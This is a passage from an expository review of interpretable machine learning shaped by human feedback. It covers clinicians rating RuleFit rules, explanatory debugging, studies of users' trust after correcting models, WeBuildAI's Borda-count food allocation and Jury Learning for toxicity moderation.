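The filtered models also needed less data. When Gennatas and colleagues trained on the original database and tested on the rebuilt one, models without the more disputed rules stopped improving at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. Models with fewer rules often need less data anyway, so the clinicians' ratings might not explain the whole difference. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the rebuilt database. If it had come only from having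 fewer rules, it should have remained.

Developers still have to decide how many rules to drop. If they tune that number on enough patients from the training hospital, they will conclude that the experts' ratings are useless. Gennatas and colleagues recommend choosing the number on separate data, ideally from another institution. All their data came from one hospital, so they showed that the method can help when records or treatments change, but not that it helps when a model moves to a new hospital.

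### What the average hides

An average rating of 3 can mean that the clinicians agree a rule is irrelevant or that they are deeply divided. Suppose thirteen clinicians rate one rule 3, one rates it 2 and one rates it 4. For another rule, seven answer 1, seven answer 5 and one answers 3. Both rules average 3. If the patients who meet each rule also die at the same rate, the two rules have the same rank gap, and a filter based only on that gap will keep both or drop both.

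The standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings spread around their average, separates the two rules. It is 0.378 for the neutral rule and 2 for the contested one. In their appendix, Gennatas and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty on each weight by the size of the rank gap divided by this standard deviation, s_k. With a gap of 40 for both rules, the multipliers are:

$$\frac{|\Delta|}{s}: \qquad \frac{40}{0.378} \approx 106 \;\text{(neutral)}, \qquad \frac{40}{2} = 20 \;\text{(contested)}$$

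The neutral rule now has a penalty more than five times as large. The contested rule keeps more of the weight that RuleFit gave it, because the clinicians' average is a poor guide when they disagree.

The soft version that Gennatas and colleagues tested made much less use of the spread. Its multiplier was:

$$1 + \gamma\, \frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k + 4\, s_{\max}}$$

The number γ sets how much the clinicians' ratings matter, and s_max is the largest standard deviation for any rule. If s_max is 2, the fraction is 4.8 for the neutral rule and 4.0 for the contested one. The extra term limits the effect of the spread to 20% and prevents division by zero when all fifteen clinicians give the same answer.

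Neither formula explains why clinicians disagree. The seven who answered 1 may have read the rule differently from the seven who answered 5, or they may have treated different kinds of patients. The standard deviation can only suggest that such hidden context exists. The formulas also treat agreement as a sign of reliability, so a mistake that every clinician shares gets the heaviest weight.

### Taking children off breathing tubes

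*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), a later study, uses the full division by the standard deviation. Extubation is the removal of a breathing tube. The model predicts whether a child in intensive care will be off the tube twelve hours later and not need it again within two days. RuleFit produced 96 rules and kept 46. The team then surveyed 25 clinicians: 12 senior doctors, 7 doctors in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists.

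Dividing the gap in rank by the standard deviation changed which rules counted as most disputed. One rule ranked 22nd in the data and 13th among the experts, a gap of 9 places. But the experts agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so its score was about 31. Another rule had a gap of 22 places and a standard deviation of 1.06, for a score of about 21.

The most disputed rule described lightly sedated children who had been intubated for only twelve hours. It ranked lowest in the data because none of these cases in the training set led to a successful extubation twelve hours later. The experts ranked it 43rd of 46, counting up from the lowest. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the survey misled the experts, who may have pictured a child whom doctors already considered ready for extubation. The zero success rate in the training data was also misleading, since the rate for such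 cases was 20% in one test set and 40% in the other.

The experts thought that another highly disputed rule made no difference to a child's chances. It still ranked 32nd on their list, because they had rated 31 other rules as worse signs. The rank of a neutral rating therefore depends on which other rules are in the survey, so the gap can be large even when the experts have no strong opinion.

Digitale and colleagues compared versions that dropped between 1 and 11 rules, as well as a soft version. The best version dropped 3 rules and kept 43. At the hospital where the team trained the model, this version had an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.817 for RuleFit without expert input. At a second hospital, its AUC was 0.799, compared with 0.791, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.013. The researchers say a difference this small is unlikely to matter to patients.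 They also had no separate data for choosing among the versions, so the best version's results may slightly overstate its performance.

These comparisons show the effect of the experts, but they don't include a black-box model. Digitale and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that rule ensembles can match random forests and gradient boosting. Their results therefore don't show whether, or by how much, a readable model performs worse than a black-box model on this task.

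The experts' answers varied with their role and experience. When Digitale and colleagues left out the nurses, therapists and trainees and used only the senior doctors' ratings, 8 of the 11 most disputed rules stayed on the list and the accuracy results were similar.

### An early-warning system with revised rules

A hospital team in Guangzhou gave its experts more influence. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a system that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level may soon become dangerously low. They trained a random forest on heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, recorded every second, and extracted 3,198 rules from it. They then used the lasso to reduce these to 389.

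Three experts then scored each rule from 1 to 3 for medical plausibility. The team dropped a rule only if all three experts gave it a 1 and its accuracy was in the bottom third. This left 180 rules. A panel of 15 experts examined the patients who had triggered each rule, proposed changes to its conditions, and settled conflicts by majority vote. Finally, the team used a computer search to set new thresholds for the revised rules.

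The finished system gives only a yes-or-no alert, so the researchers could not calculate an AUC for it as they had for the random forest. Instead, they compared the two using the F1 score, which is high only if a system detects many events and most of its alerts are correct. The table gives results for American patients whose data was not used to train either model.

| Model | F1 score | Events caught, of 2,529 | Median warning time |
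|---|---|---|---|
| 180 revised rules | 0.53 | 1,045 | 20 minutes |
| Random forest, default cut-off | 0.46 | 851 | 30 minutes |
| Random forest, cut-off tuned for F1 | 0.48 | 1,109 | 40 minutes |

The revised rules had the best F1 score, but the tuned random forest caught slightly more events and typically gave twice as much warning. Judging from the scores, about three-quarters of the rule system's alerts were correct, compared with about half of the tuned forest's. The rules might suit a ward with too many false alarms, while a ward that needs time to prepare might prefer the forest. XGBoost was a stronger black-box model than the random forest, with an AUC of 0.852 against 0.832 on the American patients.

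On the Chinese test patients, the F1 score was 0.48 for the random forest, 0.52 for the 389 rules and 0.56 for the final system. The final system included both the experts' revisions and the new thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the last increase came from the experts.

### Single rules and whole models

The clinicians in San Francisco could presumably understand each rule they rated, since most of the rules had only three to five conditions. Friedman and Popescu claim that in RuleFit, each rule's effect on a prediction is easy to understand too. Gennatas and colleagues didn't test whether the clinicians understood these effects. The clinicians rated groups of patients and were not asked to predict or explain the finished model's output.

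A clinician can judge a group's risk correctly without understanding the rule's weight, because the model adds the weights of all the rules a patient meets. Suppose one rule covers everyone with low blood pressure and adds 1.2 to the log odds of death. The invented rule about patients over 75 with low blood pressure could have a weight of −0.2. For a patient who meets both rules, they add 1.0 in total, so the patient is still at high risk. A clinician who rates the older group as high-risk is right, and the rank gap may be close to zero, but the clinician might be surprised that the rule itself lowers the prediction. Clinicians in the survey rate the patients' overall risk, while the weight is what the rule adds to the effect of the other rules.

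The model has 126 rules, so a clinician could trace one patient's score by adding up the weights of the rules that apply. Digitale and colleagues suggest showing these rules at the bedside. This would explain the score faithfully, but they haven't yet tested it with clinicians. Even with this display, an expert could not see what their own ratings had changed.

The Guangzhou system is easier to trace because any single rule can trigger an alert, and an alert usually involves only one. The rules are harder to read, averaging nine conditions each, many of them statistical measures of trend. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the raw rules are often hard to interpret, so the display groups them into nine patterns, such as rising heart rate with falling blood pressure. These patterns leave out the thresholds, and rules with different conditions can produce the same arrows on the screen.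 Staff can open a panel with the full rule, but the study doesn't measure whether they understand it.

Clinicians had less trouble with the much smaller, seven-rule model in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*. The medical experts who inspected the rules found them easy to interpret and considered all but one reasonable and useful. They could judge each rule independently because the order of the rules didn't matter. But together the seven rules covered only 56 of the 166 flagged entries in the data.

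## End users who correct a model, and what they understand afterwards

Most people who correct a model are users who notice a mistake and want to fix it, not clinicians or programmers. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer called Alice who wants her mail program to put her colleague Bob's messages about hockey in a sports folder and his messages about their project in a project folder. Alice can move a hockey message to the sports folder, but the program might then treat everything from Bob as sport. She needs more messages to teach it the difference, and the hockey season may end before she has enough.

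### Explanatory debugging

In *explanatory debugging*, the user sees the reasons for a prediction and corrects them directly. Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype called EluciDebug, which looks like a mail program and sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball. Next to each message is a cloud of the words that affected the prediction. A word's size shows how much it counts, and its colour shows which folder it makes more likely. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because the model is more likely to choose the fuller one. The user can change how much a word counts.

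The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message d, the odds of hockey against baseball are:

$$\frac{P(\text{hockey} \mid d)}{P(\text{baseball} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{hockey})}{P(\text{baseball})} \prod_n \left( \frac{P(w_n \mid \text{hockey})}{P(w_n \mid \text{baseball})} \right)^{f_n}$$

Here f_n is the number of times word w_n appears in the message. The model estimates the word probabilities by counting, and it usually adds 1 to every count so that an unseen word doesn't make the whole product zero.

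Suppose both folders hold the same amount of text, and "stanley" has appeared five times in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. Its ratio is (5 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 6. Another word, "tiger", has a ratio of ½. A message about a baseball player named Stanley contains each word once, so its odds of being about hockey are 6 × ½ = 3, and the model gives hockey a 75% chance. The user sees a large "stanley" in the cloud and lowers its importance until its ratio is 1. The odds fall to ½, the chance of hockey drops to 33%, and the message moves to the baseball folder.

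This works because the model has one weight per word. The cloud shows the ratios that the model multiplies, so the explanation is faithful, and nobody has to translate the user's correction into mathematics. The weights also mean roughly what people would guess, because a word's ratio depends almost entirely on how often that word appears in each folder, whereas the rule weights in the intensive-care model depended on one another.

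The drawback is that the model ignores overlap between words. If "stanley" and "cup" nearly always appear together, it counts the same clue twice, and a user who sees two sensible hockey words in the cloud has no reason to suspect a problem. Large vocabularies also make the model harder to explain. Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be complete without overwhelming people, but a display of ten words is incomplete if the model uses 10,000. EluciDebug therefore limits the model itself to a smaller set of words.

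In the evaluation, EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system. The traditional system had neither the explanations nor the word-level controls, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The efficiency figure is a best case, and it measures progress per correction, not the accuracy a user finally reaches.

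### Correcting a neural network's reasons

A neural network that classifies photographs has no single weight for "watermark" that a user could reduce. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the user instead corrects a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map of influential pixels, as well as the label. This can reveal when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, which feedback on the label alone would reinforce.

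The developer can turn the user's marks into extra training examples or, as here, into a penalty on the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{j} \left( A_{nj}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nj}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^{2}$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. The network gives image n a probability ŷ_nk of belonging to class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, x_nj is the value of pixel j, and A_nj is 1 if the user marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an *input gradient*, measures how fast the log probabilities change as the pixel changes.

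Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at a watermark pixel and 0.8 at a pixel on the object itself. If the user has marked the watermark, its pixel adds 0.5² × λ = 0.25λ to the loss, while the other pixel adds nothing. Training therefore makes the output less sensitive to the watermark, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied explanatory interactive learning to images of sugar beet leaves. The network had learned to recognise a leaf disease partly from the background. Feedback that marked the background as irrelevant made the network rely more on the leaf.

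Even after a successful correction, the user doesn't know what the network does with the permitted pixels. A heat map over a leaf could come from a network that detects diseased spots or from one that responds to the leaf's colour or age. The penalty also covers only small changes to the marked pixels in the marked images. A network's answer could stay the same when the watermark is slightly brightened and still change when the watermark is removed. Alice could confirm her correction by reading one number, but the user of a neural network has to test it on new images. That user can also correct only the faults that the heat map reveals.

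### Explanations with and without a way to respond

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied explanations and feedback independently. In each, 180 crowd workers reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the model's three most influential words highlighted in each email. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words the model should use.

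In the first experiment the model was weak, with an accuracy of 76.5%. Explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust it, mainly because the highlighted words showed how poor it was. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People therefore fared worst when they saw an explanation but couldn't give feedback, though there was no sign that the combination did more harm than the two effects added together.

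The second experiment used a more accurate model (94.4%), and explanations no longer had a clear effect on frustration. Asking people to name words without showing them the model's own words did reduce trust, compared with neither asking for nor showing any. Participants who saw explanations felt that they understood the model better, but the difference was barely significant and was measured with a single rating.

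Many participants misunderstood how the model learns. In the first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed them an email that the model had misclassified and asked how it would label that email now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% expected the model to label it correctly. When the researchers asked them to explain their expectations, only 13% of the 60 pointed out that the model had received nothing to learn from.

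The model didn't actually change during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers applied each participant's feedback separately and measured the average result:

| | Weak model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After one person's labels for 20 emails | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After one person's choice of words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

The weak model had trained on only 16 emails, so 20 more labels were bound to make a difference. Naming words helped slightly more, but seeing explanations changed the resulting accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is some evidence against the assumption behind explanatory debugging that people who understand a model correct it better. The experiment didn't fully test that assumption, because participants never saw what a correction did and couldn't adjust their corrections.

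### Does correcting a model reduce trust in it?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback. They showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs with boxes around human faces. The participants thought the boxes came from an AI system, but the researchers had drawn them by hand, with mistakes on 18 of the photographs.

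One group corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether the system was right or wrong about each photograph, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01) but small, with corrections accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes it more memorable. But the two groups also believed different things about their feedback, so the experiment couldn't separate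 the effect of those beliefs from the effect of making corrections.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, added the missing groups: people who corrected boxes without any promise of an update, and people who gave right-or-wrong answers believing that the system would learn from them. With 107 participants and a constant accuracy of 80%, the promise of an update had no measurable effect.

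The result for corrections was weaker than in 2020. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, but the difference in their accuracy estimates narrowly missed statistical significance, and their trust was not significantly lower. The paper's abstract still reports that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in an objective task. That claim rests mostly on the 2020 experiment. The new experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication.

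In the other two experiments in the 2026 paper, a naive Bayes model decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and displayed the five words that contributed most. Feedback on these words was more subjective than feedback on whether a face is in the box, because people can reasonably disagree about the best five words. The researchers had deliberately damaged the model by reversing the evidence for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so users had something to fix. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also edited the list of words.

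Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 crowd workers and the other with 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people treat subjective feedback as a way to shape the system, while objective feedback feels like correcting its mistakes. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in more than subjectivity, since the text system explained its answers and the face detector didn't. A stronger test would vary how subjective the feedback is within a single task.

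Participants in every group were often wrong about progress. They thought the text model became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Even people who gave no feedback thought so, so pride in one's own corrections can't fully explain the mistake. In the photograph experiment of 2026, accuracy was also constant, but participants thought it fell.

People were also poor judges of whether the system used their feedback. In the 2026 study, participants who expected updates to the face detector rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, although the system used none of it. In the 2020 study, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more with a similar statement than people who saw it stay constant. They apparently thought their feedback had caused the improvement, which was planned in advance.

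### Healthcare workers changing the training data

Some contributors see their changes take effect. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training, a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The model was a black box made of many decision trees. A dashboard showed post-hoc explanations, including the main risk factors and a few approximate decision rules, along with an estimate of data quality.

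Half of the participants worked by hand, choosing which measurements to include and setting upper and lower limits for them. The others reviewed data problems that an algorithm had found, such as too few diabetic patients or implausible zeros, and selected the corrections to apply. Each participant had 10 minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

In the manual group, 84% of participants beat the original model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. Manual work took more clicks, but a larger share of attempts improved accuracy (71% against 51%). Participants could see the results and try again, so some of the improvement may have come from trial and error.

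Trust did not change significantly in either group. Scores on a test of how the system works rose significantly only in the manual group, but the difference between the two groups' gains was far from significant (p = 0.68), so the study doesn't support the conclusion that hands-on work teaches people more. One participant in the manual group thought there was "too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly".

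Some changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose that a group of experts approve changes before they take effect, with a history that allows people to undo them. This resembles what the physicians did with the pneumonia model. The study tested only individuals, so it's unclear whether a group would have made better decisions, or how well each member would have understood the result.

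### Letting people's speed choose the model

So far, readability has been the developer's choice. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, instead let people's responses determine which model counts as readable. They look for the model M that maximises

$$p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

The first factor is high if the model predicts the data X accurately enough. The second is a *prior*, a preference for some models over others that doesn't come from the data. Developers usually base it on something easy to count, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. Lage and colleagues instead estimated it from experiments with people.

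Participants received a decision tree and a list of feature values, and were timed as they worked out the tree's prediction. The tree's score is a maximum time minus the average response time. If the maximum is 60 seconds and people take 20 on average, the tree scores 40.

The researchers trained 500 trees for each dataset and kept those above a minimum accuracy. Testing all of these on people would take too long, so they used a statistical model to predict response times for the untested ones. They subtracted the model's uncertainty from each predicted time and tested the tree with the lowest result next. For example, if the model predicts 20 seconds for one tree with an uncertainty of 2, and 22 seconds for another with an uncertainty of 6, the results are 18 and 16. They would test the second tree next because it has a better chance of being very quick to read.

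After ten rounds with each dataset, the search had found different kinds of simple trees. The trees for predicting whether a mushroom is edible had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while those for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year used the fewest features. Response times fell during both searches, but the differences were not statistically significant. The participants were machine-learning researchers, nine for the mushrooms and seven for the incomes, so other people might find different trees easy to read.

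The search also allowed some loss of accuracy to make the trees more readable. Decision trees could reach 100% accuracy on the mushroom data and 83% on the income data, and the search required at least 95% and 80%. These minimums limit how much accuracy a more readable tree could lose compared with the best tree, but they don't show how either would compare with a black box.

This is one of the few studies here in which several people's responses shaped a single model. Their response times were averaged, which can hide disagreement, just as averaging the clinicians' ratings did. Participants also never stated a preference, so none of them could tell from their own answers which tree they had helped to select.

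A pilot with crowd workers was less successful. They averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 30.9 on another, but times varied so much between people that the difference was uninformative. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with such samples would cost about $1,000. They switched to a small group who completed every quiz, which reduced the variation but made the participants less diverse.

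### One contributor among thousands

The studies differ in what happened to each person's feedback:

| Study | What participants worked with | Effect of their feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | A personal mail classifier | Changed that classifier as they worked |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | The same fixed classifier for everyone in an experiment | Changed a separate model for each person, after the session |
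| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Hand-made outputs presented as a model's | None |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 | Hand-made outputs for faces, a fixed classifier for text | None |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | A diabetes model that each person retrained | Changed that person's own version |
| Lage and colleagues | A series of decision trees shared by a small group | The group's average time guided the search |

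No participant in these studies corrected a model that thousands of other people were also correcting. EluciDebug's arithmetic suggests why this matters. In a personal classifier, one more hockey message containing "stanley" raises the word's count from 5 to 6 and its ratio from 6 to 7, if the totals barely change. If a crowd's messages contain the word 5,000 times under hockey and 999 times under baseball, the same message raises the ratio only from 5.001 to 5.002. The word cloud is as faithful as before, but the contributor will see no difference in it.

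Two of the principles behind EluciDebug are hard to follow when many people correct the same model. Kulesza and colleagues ask designers always to honour a user's feedback and to show even small changes. If one person raises the weight of "stanley" and another lowers it, a shared model can't fully reflect both changes. Designers could show each person's tiny effect, but researchers would need to test whether contributors find this informative or discouraging.

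The effect on trust is equally uncertain. Research on human teams, which Honeycutt and colleagues review, found that people trusted a decision process more when it took account of their input and less when it ignored them. An outvoted contributor may be unable to tell whether the system weighed their feedback or discarded it. Smith-Renner and colleagues collected more than 3,500 suggested words from 59 people in their first experiment, but applied each person's words to a separate model. Pooling the words would show how often the suggestions conflict, but it would take a new experiment to learn how those 59 people would judge the combined model.

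## Giving each contributor a separate model: food donations and comment moderation

Pooling many people's corrections makes it hard to see what any one person contributed. Developers can avoid this by training a separate model for each contributor and combining only the models' outputs. Two systems that work this way, one for distributing donated food and one for moderating comments, differ greatly in how much of each person's model anyone can read.

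*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. A dispatcher could handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

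The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so choosing short drives tends to favour organisations whose clients are less poor. Lee and colleagues asked 23 participants how to strike the balance: 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 donors.

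### Two ways to build a person's model

Earlier interviews had suggested eight factors that should matter: travel time, the recipient's size, its clients' access to fresh food, their income, their poverty rate, how long ago the recipient last got a donation, how many it had received recently, and the type of food.

In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get the donation. Software then fitted a weight for each factor, so that a recipient's score is a weighted sum of its factors. The model behind this is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one:

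$$P_i(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta_i^{\top}x - \beta_i^{\top}y}{s}\right)$$

Here β_i contains participant i's weights, x and y are the factors of the two recipients, s is the amount of randomness in the choices, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores differ by s, the participant chooses the higher-scoring recipient 84% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and other flexible methods on these choices, but the weighted sum predicted them best. Using the readable model therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, perhaps because a flexible model can learn little more from eight factors and a hundred or so answers per person.

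In the second session, participants wrote their own rules. They gave points to each level of each factor, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Later they answered 50 new pairs and saw graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, along with every pair on which a model's choice differed from theirs or from the other model's.

Of the 15 people who got this far, 10 chose the model the software had learned from their choices and 5 chose the rules they had written themselves. For the 14 with complete data, the learned model matched 83% of the new answers on average and the written rules matched 78%. The comparison somewhat favours the learned model because many participants had updated it after writing their rules.

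Some contributors chose a model for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Others rejected a learned model because its graphs showed a pattern they disagreed with, such as a score that rose steadily with the size of the organisation.

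The two methods also drew out different views from the same person. One staff member's choices between pairs gave a lot of weight to travel time, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations, but her written rules favoured recipients in poor areas. She chose the learned model as more practical, but it's debatable which one represents her better.

### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the *Borda count* combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one in position k on a list gets m − k points. The recipient with the most points across all lists is first in the combined ranking.

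Suppose a carload of bread could go to a shelter, a pantry or an after-school programme. To keep the sums short, the models here use only two factors, closeness and need, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The shelter has 0.9 for closeness and 0.2 for need, the pantry 0.6 and 0.7, and the programme 0.1 and 0.9. A staff member's model has a weight of 3 for closeness and 1 for need, so the shelter scores 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9. A volunteer's weights are 1 and 1, and those of someone who works for a recipient organisation are 1 and 5. The table gives each model's scores, with Borda points in brackets.

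| | Shelter | Pantry | After-school programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member's model | 2.9 (2) | 2.5 (1) | 1.2 (0) |
| Volunteer's model | 1.1 (1) | 1.3 (2) | 1.0 (0) |
| Recipient employee's model | 1.9 (0) | 4.1 (1) | 4.6 (2) |
| Points, equal votes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Points, weighted votes | 111 | 108 | 48 |

With equal votes the pantry wins, although only the volunteer's model puts it first. But every participant except one thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With these weights for the three voters in the example, the shelter gets 2 × 46 + 19 = 111 points and narrowly beats the pantry.

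In the real system, the members of each group shared its votes equally. Each of the three staff members had about 15 votes and each of the six donors fewer than 2, so one staff member had about as many votes as eight donors. The donors had agreed that their group should have the least say, or tie for the least. Contributors chose few of the aggregation rules in earlier sections this openly.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and works well with rankings that are noisy estimates of what people want. Moving a recipient up someone's list never lowers its final rank. However, the rule can reject a majority's first choice, as *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) points out. If three of five voters rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

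The rule also ignores how strongly anyone prefers one option to the next. In the table, the volunteer's model separates the pantry from the shelter by only 0.2, but that gap is worth one point, just like the staff member's much larger gap between the pantry and the programme. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits the damage this can do in a large electorate whose votes are partly random. The best option's average benefit is at most this many times the Borda winner's:

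$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

In this formula, β is a single number that rises as the votes become less random. The limit is about 2.6 at β = 2 and grows with β, because people who vote without error don't reveal how strong their preferences are. The Borda count also matters for chatbots, since a reward model trained on pooled choices can follow it even if nobody chose it.

### How participants responded to the explanations

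A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice. The screen shows each organisation's Borda score next to the highest possible score, and its average rank in each of the four groups. Both figures are faithful because they come directly from the vote.

The screen also highlights a factor in yellow if the organisation is in the top 10% of recipients for it. For example, a pantry in a very poor area would have its poverty rate highlighted. The highlighting is less faithful because it doesn't depend on anyone's weights, so it could mark a factor that had almost no effect on the ranking.

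Participants generally liked the vote. Four saw it as democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word, and five liked that every organisation got a score. This is fairly weak evidence for this particular rule, since three participants found it hard to think of an alternative.

Participants could see that the top twelve often contained no group's favourite, so seven of them asked to see each group's first choice as well. Aggregation can therefore produce recommendations that no group would have put first, even when every individual model is readable.

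Seeing other people's models sometimes changed minds. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member began to question her assumption. Staff also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations.

One volunteer, however, trusted the non-profit less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it. She also wondered whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had, but she couldn't find this out from the screen.

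All the participants said that taking part improved their view of the algorithm's fairness. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people behind it. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how much they could see their own models reflected in the results, but did not test whether they could predict a recommendation or say how their model had affected it.

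### Were the allocations better?

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
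| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but without favouring poorer areas.

These figures come from a simulation. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but dispatchers faced other constraints, which may have caused some of the unevenness. The simulation also did not test a single model trained on everyone's choices. It therefore suggests that the algorithm might improve on tired dispatchers, but does not show whether 23 separate models allocate food better than one.

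### A jury of predicted annotators

Describing an online comment takes more than the eight factors that are enough for a food pantry. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how each individual annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. A moderator can then choose which kinds of annotator should decide.

The system learned from an existing dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the 17,280 annotators had given details such as their gender, race, age and political affiliation. When scores of 1 or more count as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier trained on the majority's labels would ignore the minority's labels.

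Gordon and colleagues treat the task like film recommendation, where a site predicts one viewer's rating from their past ratings and those of similar viewers. The difference is that every comment is new, so the system can't look up what other people thought of it and has to rely on the text. The prediction works in three steps:

- A language model pre-trained on tweets turns the comment into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The system learns a further embedding for each annotator and for each group an annotator belongs to.
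- A neural network, called a Deep & Cross Network, takes all of these embeddings together. One part multiplies features with each other, which lets an annotator's age matter more for some comments than for others. The other part is an ordinary deep network that can pick up less regular combinations.
- The network outputs one number, the score it expects this annotator to give this comment.

The group embeddings help because most annotators rated only about 20 comments. With these embeddings, the network can also learn about an annotator from the ratings of others in the same groups, while the personal embedding records how that annotator differs from them.

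A moderator fills a jury's twelve seats by describing who should sit in each, for instance "a woman" or "a Black conservative". The system picks random annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and takes the average. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median average. For example, if five juries had averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, the verdict would be 1.1, which counts as toxic. The moderator would also see that two of the five juries disagreed.

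The toxicity experiments averaged the jurors' scores, so a comment could be judged toxic even when most jurors would see nothing wrong with it, which the word "jury" might obscure. For example, if seven jurors would give a comment 0 and five would give it 3, the average is 15/12 = 1.25 and the verdict is toxic. The system can take a majority vote instead.

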